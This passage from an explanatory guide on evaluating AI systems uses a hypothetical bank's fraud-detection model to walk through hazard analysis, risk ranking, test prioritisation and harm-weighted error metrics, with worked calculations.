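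| Share of frauds stopped before the money leaves | Fraudulent payment leaves the account | Stolen savings |
| Staged calls in which an actor, playing a customer whom a fraudster has coached, asks for a release | Fraudulent payment leaves the account | Stolen savings |
| Share of blocked customers who find a working way to contest the block | No working way to contest a block | Unpaid rent |
| Wrong blocks and release times, compared between groups | One group's genuine payments blocked more often | Worse service for that group; unpaid rent |
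| Overall accuracy | None | None |

An accuracy score does not measure how long a bank takes to lift a wrongful block. Model A wrongly blocks 1,000 genuine payments a month, and its accuracy would be 99.82% whether the bank released them after a minute or a month.

The scenarios also help the team to define this test. The clock should start when the software blocks the payment, not when the customer calls, because she may not know about the block. It should run until she can pay, because the software might block her again after staff press the release button. Suppose the bank restores 900 of the 1,000 customers' payments after one hour and the other 100 after five days. The average wait is (900 × 1 + 100 × 120) ÷ 1,000, or 12.9 hours, which is far from what any customer experienced. A more informative criterion would require 99% of these customers to be able to pay within two hours, which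 the bank would fail because only 90% can.

An accuracy score doesn't measure whether customers learn how to contest a block. The bank's message log could be misleading, because it only records what the bank sent. Suppose the bank sent instructions to 200 customers whose payments it wrongly blocked, then followed up and found that only 150 saw them and only 110 of those reached someone who could help. The test result is 55%, not the 100% suggested by the log. The bank could also block some test accounts on purpose, lock them out of the app and have staff try to contest the blocks.

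### Reviewing the tests

A reviewer from outside the team can check the table in both directions. Starting from the hazards, she looks for any that have no test. The four original hazards each have at least one, but the fifth, revealing account details to the wrong person, has none. The team added it late and never returned to it. The team could test for it with staged calls in which an actor who is not the customer asks why the bank has blocked a payment.

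She goes through the tests to find any that don't address a listed hazard, and overall accuracy is one. Even a system that blocked nothing would score well on it, so the bank can't treat accuracy as evidence that customers are safe from any of the hazards. It can still use accuracy as a quick check after each update.

The reviewer also needs to check whether each link is real, since a team could write "unpaid rent" beside any test it liked. She can ask which scenario would become more likely if the test result got worse. For example, a rise in the share of customers blocked again would suggest that confirmations aren't reaching the software. If nobody can name a scenario, the team probably added the link for appearance.

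Having a test for each hazard also does not mean that the bank has covered every cause. The bank could catch more frauds before the money leaves and still release payments when a fraudster has coached the customer, which is why that hazard has two tests. The table also shows gaps only for hazards already on the list. If nobody had thought of the impostor on the telephone, the table would not have shown that a test for it was missing.

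The links also help when something changes. If the bank rewrites its block messages, it can look up the hazards that depend on them and repeat the relevant tests. The table doesn't show which tests to run first, because STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) compares STPA with FMEA, a scoring method that does estimate likelihood.

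### Boundaries drawn too narrowly

The team's choice of what counts as part of the system limits what it can find. If the bank had counted only the model, it would have left out the call centre, and so the tests of release times and of contesting a block. A bank that hires another company to run its call centre can still set standards in the contract, so outsourcing is not a good reason to leave the call centre out.

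Analysts often leave out development as well. In 29 of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues reviewed, the analysis covered only the system in operation. They object that a machine learning failure may start in the training data or the design of the model, where observing the finished system might not reveal it. Suppose the bank records a blocked payment as genuine only if the customer contests it. Customers who give up would then appear in the data as fraudsters, and the next model would learn to block people like them. An analysis that began at release would miss the source of the problem.

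However, a wide boundary can make the analysis unmanageable. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon instead draw several smaller boundaries, for example around data collection, model development and use, and trace the connections between them. The bank could do the same, as long as somebody is responsible for the connections.

### Social effects and unknown uses

STPA describes relationships in terms of control and feedback, which suits a command to block a payment better than much of social life. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that it can miss shared decisions and people's influence on one another. Suppose word spreads in a neighbourhood that the bank blocks transfers to relatives abroad, and people whose transfers it has never blocked start carrying cash instead. This may make them less safe, but nobody gave a command and no feedback reached the bank. An analyst could draw an arrow labelled "reputation"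 from the bank to the neighbourhood, but it would explain very little. The team would do better to record the concern in the ethical matrix and investigate it through interviews.

The method also depends on knowing how people will use the system. A company that sells a fraud model to many banks may not know whether the banks' call centres open at weekends, or whether their customers are large firms or people living from one payday to the next. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon faced this problem with image generators, which people can use for almost anything. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, because they couldn't tell which hazards anyone could control within it. So they chose a specific use, making and publishing a storyboard for a video, in which someone chooses the prompts, sets the safety filters and decides whether to publish.

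The supplier of a fraud model could likewise analyse a few specific uses and list the conditions it has assumed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) provides a format in which each hazard entry has separate fields, including the area of application, the users, the event that triggers the hazard, any protected characteristic involved and the possible effects. If an entry listed "call centre open at all hours", a bank whose lines close at six would know to redo that part of the analysis. The supplier's analysis covers only the uses it thought of, so each bank still needs to examine its own.

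### Whether the system should exist

STPA helps a team make a system safer, but it can't settle whether anyone should build the system, because its definition of a hazard takes the system's purpose for granted. The handbook explains that "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though flying can lead to a crash, because nobody would build aircraft if flight itself counted as one. This approach is sensible when people broadly agree that the system is worth having, but it works less well when they object to its normal operation. An analyst studying Rite Aid's facial recognition could have listed false accusations as a loss and designed tests for false matches. But a customer who didn't want a pharmacy to scan her face would have objected even if every match had been correct.

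The method also does not determine how many late rent payments are acceptable to prevent a given amount of theft. The team can list both losses and trace their causes, but the people affected may weigh them differently than the bank does.

Other kinds of assessment come closer to addressing whether to build a system at all. According to Metcalf and colleagues, environmental assessors compare a project with what would happen if it didn't go ahead or if another project took its place. The bank could compare its system with blocking no payments, or with asking customers to confirm unusual ones. Such a comparison will change little unless someone has the power to act on it. Metcalf and colleagues note that a company that commissions an assessment of its own effect on human rights often decides which findings to address. If the bank's fraud department both writes the comparison and decides whether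 to keep the system, it is unlikely to recommend switching the system off.

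## Deciding which tests come first

The hypothetical bank now has a list of tests, each linked to a hazard, but not enough staff to run them all this month. Its team can begin by ranking the hazards and putting tests for the worst ones near the top. It then has to compare the tests themselves, because a test for a serious hazard may take weeks and change nothing, while one for a lesser hazard may take an afternoon and lead to a quick repair.

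### Scoring failures with FMEA

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step of a system can fail and scores each failure. The US military set out a version of it in 1949, and engineers have since used it on spacecraft, nuclear power plants and cars.

In their comparison of FMEA with STPA, Rismani and colleagues describe FMEA in seven steps. A team lists what each part or step has to do, and how it could fail. It describes the effect of each failure and scores the severity from 1 to 10. It finds the cause and scores how likely the failure is to occur. It identifies the controls that could reveal the failure and scores detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN), then recommends actions, starting with the failures that have the highest RPNs.

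Sources word the detection scale differently, and reversing it makes the ranking wrong. Rismani and colleagues describe the likelihood of detection as running from "least to most likely", but they also treat a higher RPN as a higher risk. Taken literally, these instructions conflict, because a failure that everyone would notice at once would score 10 for detection and move up the list. The detection score usually measures how difficult the failure is to detect, so 1 means the bank would almost certainly notice the failure in time, and 10 means it almost certainly wouldn't.

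The bank's team might score three failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's confirmation sits in a queue and her rent is late | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Staff release a transfer to a fraudster, who takes a customer's savings | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The software delays a small purchase | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

Stolen savings and a delayed purchase get the same RPN, because 10 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4 × 5 both equal 60. Another 22 combinations of scores also give 60. A score from 1 to 10 ranks failures but doesn't measure how far apart they are. If the delayed purchase costs a customer £20 and the theft costs her £10,000, the theft is 500 times as bad, but its severity score is only about three times as high. If the team lowered the theft's occurrence score from 2 to 1, its RPN would fall to 30, and the delayed purchase would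 rank above it.

In 2019, the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority, which indicates how much a failure needs further work. A team that keeps the RPN can at least start by reviewing every failure with a severity score of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* raises a more basic objection to using FMEA on AI. Engineers developed the method for hardware, whose parts fail randomly at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. FMEA also concentrates on individual parts, so it can miss harm from how they interact, as when the alert that blocks a payment also locks the customer out of the bank's app.

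This objection is strongest for the fraud model. The bank could still use FMEA on its call centre, where it can count how often a confirmation goes astray. There is little evidence from practice either way. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies in 2022 and found that FMEA and STPA could give useful structure to their work, though the industry's pace would make either hard to adopt. The interviews recorded first reactions to the methods, so they don't show whether FMEA leads a team to the right tests.

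### The hazard risk index

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe a simpler ranking that they used at OpenAI to assess Codex, an early language model that wrote computer code. Their hazard risk index combines a severity category from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) with a probability level from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each combination leads to a decision.

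| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Accept after review |
| Probable (B) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| Occasional (C) | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| Remote (D) | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept |
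| Improbable (E) | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept |

In one example from Khlaaf and colleagues, Codex writes code that treats groups of people unfairly, such as a program that assumes everyone is either male or female. They rated this hazard 2B and expected controls such as usage policies and blocked outputs to lower it to 2C, which would move it from "stop and fix" to a decision for senior managers. They noted that the rating also had to reflect how the harm was distributed, since it could fall mainly on particular groups.

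Khlaaf and colleagues rated another hazard, that Codex would help someone build a weapons system, catastrophic but improbable (1E) because Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified problems. A more capable model would need a new rating. They had tested what Codex could do before they estimated any probabilities, so a team may need some test results before it can rank the hazards that determine its other tests.

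The bank's team should agree on what words such as "a few" and "many" mean in the severity categories before it rates any hazard. An error with serious consequences for "a few individuals" is major, while one that affects "many individuals" is critical. Suppose delays in releasing payments are probable and cause 40 customers a month to miss their rent. If the bank counts 40 as "a few", the hazard is 3B and senior managers can accept it, but if it counts 40 as "many", the hazard is 2B and the bank must stop and fix it.

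### Problems with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines categories of severity and likelihood. Organisations like risk matrices because anyone can read them, but the matrices often rank risks badly. A typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

One reason is that each category covers a wide range. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* defines "occasional" as a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. Hazards with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.09 would get the same rating, although the second is 45 times as likely.

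A matrix can also put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the bank calls a hazard "frequent" if it affects at least 100 customers a month, and "major" if it costs each of them between £100 and £1,000 on average. Late fees affect 110 customers a month and cost them £110 each, a total of £12,100. Missed flights affect 90 customers a month and cost them £900 each, a total of £81,000. Both hazards are major but only late fees are frequent, so the matrix ranks late fees higher, even though missed flights cost customers more than six times as much. Such reversals are a particular danger when the more frequent hazards are the milder ones, as they often are, and a matrix can then do worse than ranking the hazards at random.

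Ratings can't be added together, either. If the bank divides late rent into five scenarios and rates each of them "low", the matrix doesn't show that together they make a serious problem. A team could lower all its ratings by splitting its hazards into more detailed scenarios.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues instead for fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions. The bank could estimate that late rent affects between 20 and 200 customers a month, most likely 60, rather than calling it "occasional". The range shows the uncertainty, and the bank can still multiply the estimate by a cost and add the result to other estimates. Khlaaf and colleagues used categories partly because numerical data weren't always available for a new kind of system. When a team has no data, precise-looking numbers would be no better than categories.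 The bank has payment records and complaints, so it can usually do better than a matrix. It could still use the grid to settle in advance who has the authority to accept a risk.

### When the likelihood is unknown

The bank can estimate some likelihoods easily, because it knows how many payments it blocks each month and can investigate a sample of them. But it can't know how soon fraudsters will invent a story that gets past its call-centre staff. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* calls the probability of failure in AI an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

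A team in this position can rank hazards by severity first, then use what it knows about likelihood to order those of similar severity. The bank would put lost savings and lost tenancies at the top, then late fees and missed journeys, then brief delays. Within each group, it would start with hazards that have already appeared in complaints or at other banks. It shouldn't record an unknown likelihood as low. Not knowing how often a hazard occurs is a reason to test for it, since the test may provide an estimate.

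Ranking by severity can postpone tests for common, moderate harms indefinitely, because tests for rare disasters always come first. If each of Model A's 1,000 wrong blocks cost the customer £20, the monthly total would be £20,000, twice the loss from one £10,000 theft. The bank could therefore reserve perhaps a quarter of its testing time for hazards that affect many people slightly.

### What a day of testing is worth

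To decide how long to spend on each test, the team needs to consider what the bank would do differently after seeing the result, as well as how the hazards rank. If the bank would do nothing differently, the test has no decision value, however serious the hazard. El Filali and Bedar (2026) make a similar point in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* when they call evaluation "decisional". They expect results to determine whether an organisation releases a system, returns to an earlier version or refers a problem to someone more senior.

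The team can check whether a test has decision value by writing down, before running it, which results would lead to which actions. Suppose the bank has already committed to Model A for the next year. Another comparison with Model B couldn't change that choice, but a test of how fast staff release blocked payments could lead the bank to hire more staff. A test with no decision value for the bank may still be worth running, for instance because a regulator requires the figure or customers would use it to choose a bank.

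To roughly estimate the value of a test that could change something, the bank multiplies the chance that the test produces a finding it acts on by the harm to customers that the action would avoid, then divides by the number of days the test takes. The harm figures here are invented, and a real bank would first have to estimate how much each kind of error harms its customers.

| Test | Days | Chance of a finding that the bank acts on | Harm avoided if it acts | Expected harm avoided per day |
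|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of last month's accuracy run | 1 | 2% | £50,000 | £1,000 |
| Staged calls from coached "customers" | 5 | 20% | £250,000 | £10,000 |
| Wrong blocks among new customers | 10 | 30% | £500,000 | £15,000 |

New customers have little payment history, so the model may often mistake their ordinary payments for fraud. The test takes ten times as long as the accuracy run, but each day spent on it is worth 15 times as much.

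The 30% is a guess, so the team should check how wrong it could be before the order changes. At 2%, the test on new customers would be worth £500,000 × 0.02 ÷ 10, or £1,000 a day, the same as the accuracy run. The test on new customers therefore comes before the accuracy run whether the true chance is 10% or 40%. The team would need a better estimate to choose between the test on new customers and the staged calls, because the two are worth the same if the chance for new customers is 20%.

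The order can also change when a test needs less staff time. If the bank automated the accuracy run so that it took 15 minutes of staff time, or 1/32 of an eight-hour day, its value per day would rise to £32,000 and it should go first. The run would still avoid only £1,000 of expected harm in total, because repeating it on the same data would reveal nothing new. The bank should therefore run it once and move on to something else.

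A test can also rank low in this calculation only because managers are reluctant to act on its findings. The chance in the table combines the chance of finding a problem with the chance that managers do something about it. For new customers, 30% might mean a 40% chance of finding a problem and a 75% chance of action. If the chance of action were only 2.5%, the combined chance would be 1% and the test's value would drop to £500 a day, below that of the accuracy run. The bank should then keep the test and change who decides what to do about the findings.

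### Weighing information against burden

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide which tests to require from a company. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate severe, large-scale risks. EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately, so an evaluation they impose must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the choice of tests. The paper grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work, but it doesn't state official policy.

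An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria, which the table applies to the bank's staged calls.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Conditions resemble real use | Actors ring the real call centre on a busy evening |
| Sensitive | The test can detect a meaningful change | The calls are hard enough that staff don't handle every one correctly |
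| Specific | The test concerns the risk in question | Actors use stories from scams on the bank's own customers |
| Rigorous | The method follows measurement science | Two assessors score each recording by the same written rules |

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how far it intrudes on the provider's business or its users. Suppose the bank could measure release times in two days from its own logs or in ten days by interviewing customers. If the logs were reliable, the interviews would be unnecessary unless the bank also wanted to know who had missed a rent payment, which the logs wouldn't show.

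Balance means that the burden of an evaluation must not clearly outweigh the information it provides. Mougan and colleagues would consider how risky the model seems, how confident the assessors are in that estimate, and how much the provider can afford. When nobody has estimated the risk, they suggest using early signs, such as how the developer trained the model and how many people it could reach. For the bank's new customers, such signs might be how many joined this year and how little history the model has for each.

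They recommend starting with cheap tests and adding expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. They compare three evaluations:

- HonestCyberEval gives the model strong hints, including the section of code that contains the flaw, and costs little to run.
- BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts, but it takes more effort to set up.
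- CyberGym covers more flaws under highly realistic conditions and appears to cost the most.

A model that clearly fails even with strong hints is unlikely to succeed without them, so a less demanding test may be enough to rule out a high risk. If the model succeeds with the hints, it might still fail in real conditions, and a regulator could then require one of the more demanding tests.

The same approach works for the bank, except that the informative result is a bad one. If staff release money to an actor with a crude story, the bank knows it has a problem without hiring a better actor. If staff see through the crude story, they might still believe a good one, so the bank should continue with more convincing calls.

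Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed way to measure how informative an evaluation is or to weigh that against its burden, so their framework organises the argument but doesn't settle it. A small provider can afford less testing than a large one, but its customers lose just as much when something goes wrong. Mougan and colleagues partly address this concern by giving considerable weight to continuing to test until assessors are confident in their risk estimate.

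### How many clean cases are enough

The cost of a test depends heavily on how many cases it needs. If a team checks *n* cases and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule comes from the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*. The team wants enough cases to make that chance no more than 5%. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 and rounding up gives *n* = 2,995. About 3,000 clean cases are therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

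| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If even one of the 3,000 cases failed, the team would need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second failure, to support the same limit. The cases must also be independent and resemble a random sample of those the system will meet. If all 3,000 test calls used the same story, the team would learn little about how the system handles any other story.

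Some limits are too expensive to demonstrate in this way. At ten minutes per payment, an investigator would need 500 hours, or more than 60 working days, to check 3,000 payments. If 100 staged calls led to no wrongful releases, the bank could claim only that the rate of wrongful releases is below about 3%. That may be far too high for a mistake that costs a customer her savings. The bank might do better to use a few calls to look for weaknesses and spend the rest of the money on a safeguard, such as requiring a second member of staff to approve large releases.

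### Scoring an order of test cases

When each case takes ten minutes to check, it matters which cases the investigators see first. Software engineers call this problem test case prioritisation and have studied it for decades. A model can process a million payments quickly, but people may have to work out, much more slowly, which of its decisions were wrong. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling the ImageNet image collection took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. An automated method orders the unlabelled cases so that people find as many errors as possible in the time they have.

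Researchers usually score such an order by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For *n* cases containing *m* errors, where Tᵢ is the position of error number *i*, the formula is:

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) ÷ (*n* × *m*) + 1 ÷ (2*n*)

Suppose two of ten payments contain errors. If investigators check those two first and third, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 0.85. If they check them eighth and tenth, it is 0.15. A random order scores about 0.5 on average.

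APFD treats all errors as equally serious and all cases as equally expensive to check. *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization* (Elbaum and Malishevsky, 2001) proposed a metric that lets severity and cost vary. For each error, the usual form of this metric takes the share of the testing cost that remains halfway through the case that reveals it. It then averages those shares, giving more weight to more severe errors.

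If all ten payments take the same effort to check, an error in position 1 has a share of 0.95 and one in position 9 has a share of 0.15. Suppose one error costs a customer £20 and the other £400. Swapping their positions leaves the APFD unchanged but greatly changes the weighted score.

| Order | APFD | Weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|
| £20 error in position 1, £400 error in position 9 | 0.55 | (20 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.15) ÷ 420 = 0.19 |
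| £400 error in position 1, £20 error in position 9 | 0.55 | (400 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.15) ÷ 420 = 0.91 |

The problem also arises outside banking. *Prioritization of Test Cases with Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities* studied certification tests for three smart-TV applications and found that most existing metrics were unsuitable because running times and fault severity varied so much. But recent research on machine learning still mostly uses plain APFD.

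### Uncertainty and harm

Feng and colleagues' DeepGini method puts the cases a model is least certain about first. It scores each case as 1 − Σp², where p is the probability that the model gives each possible answer. If a model gives a payment a 50% chance of being fraud and a 50% chance of being genuine, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50. If it gives 90% and 10%, the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18. The 50/50 payment therefore goes to the investigators first.

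This order makes sense if the aim is to find as many errors as possible, but it may be the wrong one for reducing harm. Suppose a mistake on the 50/50 payment would cost the customer £20, while one on the 90/10 payment would cost her £400. Multiplying each score by the harm gives 0.50 × 20 = 10 and 0.18 × 400 = 72, so the 90/10 payment should go first.

A DeepGini score isn't the probability of an error, so the 10 and 72 are useful only for ranking. If the model's probabilities are accurate and it chooses the more likely answer, the chance of a mistake is 50% for one payment and 10% for the other. The expected harms are then £10 and £40, which put the payments in the same order.

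The bank has another reason to use the probability of a mistake. It may block a payment that is probably genuine, because missing a fraud could cost so much. Only 24.2% of the payments that Model B blocks are fraudulent. If the software blocks a payment with a 21% chance of being fraud, that decision has a 79% chance of being wrong. But the payment's DeepGini score is only 0.33, so it would go behind every 50/50 payment. That order is backwards for a bank looking for wrong blocks, because blocking a 50/50 payment is less likely to be a mistake.

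DeepGini is also poor at finding confident mistakes. When a fraudster persuades a customer to transfer her savings, the customer uses her own phone and password, so the model might assign a 99% probability that the payment is genuine. The score is then 0.02, which puts the payment near the bottom of the list. Weighting by harm helps if the transfer is large, but it can't fully correct for a severely overconfident model.

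### How well automated ordering works

Feng and colleagues found that DeepGini was better than coverage-based methods, which favour inputs that activate more of a neural network's internal units. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) also cites earlier studies in which DeepGini found mistakes more efficiently than coverage-based or random selection. Newer methods don't always improve on it.

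*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these recent comparisons. It compares 22 existing methods across 18 settings. These consist of four sets of images and two sets of text, each used in its original form, with natural corruption such as blur or typing errors, and with some inputs altered to fool the model. Coverage methods did worst overall. Methods based on simple uncertainty had average ranks between 5.8 and 8.3, while more elaborate recent methods ranged from 5.8 to 10.7.

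DeepGini's APFD was between 0.77 and 0.91 on the original data. When the data included inputs altered to fool the model, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 on three of the six sets, no better than a random order. This result should worry a bank, because fraudsters also try to make their payments look normal to the model.

Li and colleagues propose a method that compares each case with the training examples and combines two signs of a possible error: the case is nearly as close to another class as to the predicted one, and it is unlike the usual examples of the predicted class. For example, a payment could resemble genuine payments more than frauds and still be unlike anything the bank had seen before. The method ranked first in 14 settings and second in the other four. On the three sets where DeepGini did no better than chance, the method scored 0.67, 0.56 and 0.66. This is a clear improvement,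 but the method is still far from reliable at finding deliberate deception.

A bank with a working model may care more about what changes when it retrains the model. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) looks for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It combines four signs: how close a case is to known failures of this kind, how much the predicted probability has changed, whether the prediction has crossed or approached the decision threshold, and how much the nearby training examples have changed. In tests on data about bank marketing, credit card defaults, income and hospital readmissions, with five types of model and four kinds of simulated update, it had the highest average APFD in all 80 combinations. Its average lead over DeepGini was 0.135 on the bank marketing data and 0.224 on the credit card data.

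Part of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because Srinivasan and Raphael's method uses the old model's predictions and the four rival methods do not. If the old model was right about a case and the new one is wrong, their predictions must differ. The bank could therefore start with the much simpler method of listing every payment on which the two models disagree. If there are 600 such payments in a month, they include every new error for that month, and the bank could then rank them by potential harm.

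Both 2026 studies count every error equally, so neither shows which method would prevent the most harm. The methods also order only the cases within a test of the model, so none of them would lead the bank to check whether anyone answers the telephone.

The rule of three requires a random sample, so it can't be used with a list that puts likely errors first. The bank could use most of its investigators' time on payments with a high expected harm and the rest on a random sample. Model A makes only 1,800 errors in a million decisions, so 200 payments picked at random from all payments would contain no error about 70% of the time. The bank would learn more by taking the random sample from large transfers that the model confidently allowed, and ringing those customers to ask who had told them to send the money.

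## Choosing an error metric that reflects the harm

Model A scores higher than Model B on accuracy and F1, but to find out which model is better for customers, the hypothetical bank has to estimate how much each kind of error harms them.

### Expected harm of the two models

Expected harm is the number of errors of each kind multiplied by the average harm from an error of that kind, summed across all kinds. Suppose interviews and complaints suggest that a missed fraud costs a customer £400 on average, after any refund, and that a wrongful block costs £20 in fees, time and worry.

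| Choice | Missed frauds | Wrongful blocks | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 × £400 = £320,000 | 1,000 × £20 = £20,000 | £340,000 |
| Model B | 400 × £400 = £160,000 | 5,000 × £20 = £100,000 | £260,000 |
| Block nothing | 2,000 × £400 = £800,000 | £0 | £800,000 |

Model B causes £80,000 less harm, although it makes three times as many errors as Model A. Blocking nothing is by far the worst choice, despite being more accurate than Model B.

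If a wrongful block cost £60, Model A's total would be £380,000 and Model B's £460,000, so Model A would be better. To find the break-even point, let *b* be the cost of a wrongful block in pounds and set the two totals equal:

320,000 + 1,000*b* = 160,000 + 5,000*b*

This gives 4,000*b* = 160,000, so *b* is £40. Only the ratio between the two costs affects the choice. Model B wrongly blocks ten more payments for every extra fraud it stops, so it is better whenever a missed fraud is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful block.

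The bank therefore doesn't need an exact figure. If its researchers are confident that a wrongful block costs between £10 and £30, it can choose Model B, which is better throughout that range. If they can only narrow the cost to between £30 and £50, the bank should interview more blocked customers, because another accuracy test wouldn't settle the question.

The calculation can use either the firm's costs or the customer's, so a reader has to check whose were included. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a software tutorial, uses card fraud to show how to accept or reject transactions according to a "business metric". Suppose the bank refunds £400 for each missed fraud and spends £2 of staff time on each wrongful block. Its own costs would be £322,000 with Model A and £170,000 with Model B, so it would choose Model B even if each wrongful block cost the customer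 £60.

### From harm to a blocking threshold

The same two costs determine when the software should block a payment. The rule in Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost for each case. If a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent, allowing it has an expected harm of £400 × *p*, and blocking it has an expected harm of £20 × (1 − *p*). Blocking does less harm when *p* is above this threshold:

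cost of a wrongful block ÷ (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a missed fraud)

The threshold is 20 ÷ 420, or 4.8%, if a wrongful block costs £20, and 60 ÷ 460, or 13.0%, if it costs £60. At 4.8%, the software would block some payments that are 95% likely to be genuine. That is reasonable if a missed fraud is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block.

These thresholds are consistent with the totals for the two models. Model B blocks 4,400 more payments than Model A and catches 400 more frauds, so about 9.1% of the extra blocks are correct. That is above the 4.8% threshold, below the 13.0% one, and equal to the threshold for a £40 block (40 ÷ 440).

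Averages of £400 and £20 won't suit every payment. If a theft would cost the customer £10,000 and a block £20, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If the payment is rent due today, a block might cost £300 and a theft £800, which puts the threshold at 27.3%.

The formula also assumes that correct decisions harm nobody. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, with a value for each of the four possible outcomes. Suppose a correct block also costs the customer £20 of trouble, and a missed fraud costs £400 in all. Blocking a fraud then saves £380, and the threshold becomes 20 ÷ (20 + 380), or 5%.

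To use any of these thresholds, the bank needs calibrated scores. For example, about 5% of the payments that the model gives a 5% chance of fraud should turn out to be fraudulent. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, the scores need to be calibrated only around the thresholds the bank might use. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a model that gave every payment a 0.2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated at the bank but wouldn't identify any frauds.

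Scores can be badly calibrated because developers trained the model on a sample with an unusually high share of fraudulent payments. Suppose half the training payments were fraudulent, and the model gives a payment a 96% chance of fraud, which is odds of 24 to 1. At the bank, the odds that a payment is fraudulent are 1 to 499. The corrected odds are 24 to 499, or a 4.6% chance, so the software should allow the payment if the threshold is 4.8%.

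The bank should also try new thresholds before it replaces a model. Suppose engineers lower Model A's threshold, and it then misses 450 frauds and wrongly blocks 3,500 genuine payments. The expected harm would be £180,000 from missed frauds and £70,000 from wrongly blocked payments, at £20 each. The total of £250,000 is slightly less than Model B's current total.

### The metrics that researchers report

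Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should judge a yes-or-no classifier by the consequences of its decisions. To find out how researchers evaluate classifiers now, they used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health).

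Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases. The Brier score and log loss, which assess predicted probabilities, each appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

A more capable language model confirmed the overall pattern, and people spot-checked a handful of papers. These checks are enough to support the finding of a large gap between accuracy and the Brier score. The critique also argues that most of these metrics don't suit the decisions people make with the models. The evidence for this is weaker because Flores and colleagues left the type of decision out of their published count, saying that classifying it took more complex reasoning.

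The cost model comes from a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs *C*, whether or not a storm arrives, and failing to act before a storm costs *L*. The relative cost *c* is *C* ÷ *L*. Compared with a perfect decision, a false alarm costs an extra *c* and a miss an extra 1 − *c*, in units of *L*. At the bank, a wrongful block costs £20 more than a perfect decision and a missed fraud costs £400 more, so *c* is 20 ÷ 420, or 4.8%. For a calibrated model, the best threshold equals *c*.

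Accuracy corresponds to a *c* of 50%, which treats both errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

Net benefit, a metric from medical research, can weight the two errors differently. It is usually expressed as a share of all cases, but a count is easier to follow. The bank would take the number of frauds caught and subtract the number of wrongful blocks multiplied by 20 ÷ 400. Model A scores 1,200 − 50, or 1,150, and Model B scores 1,600 − 250, or 1,350. The difference is equivalent to 200 frauds at £400 each, the same £80,000 as before.

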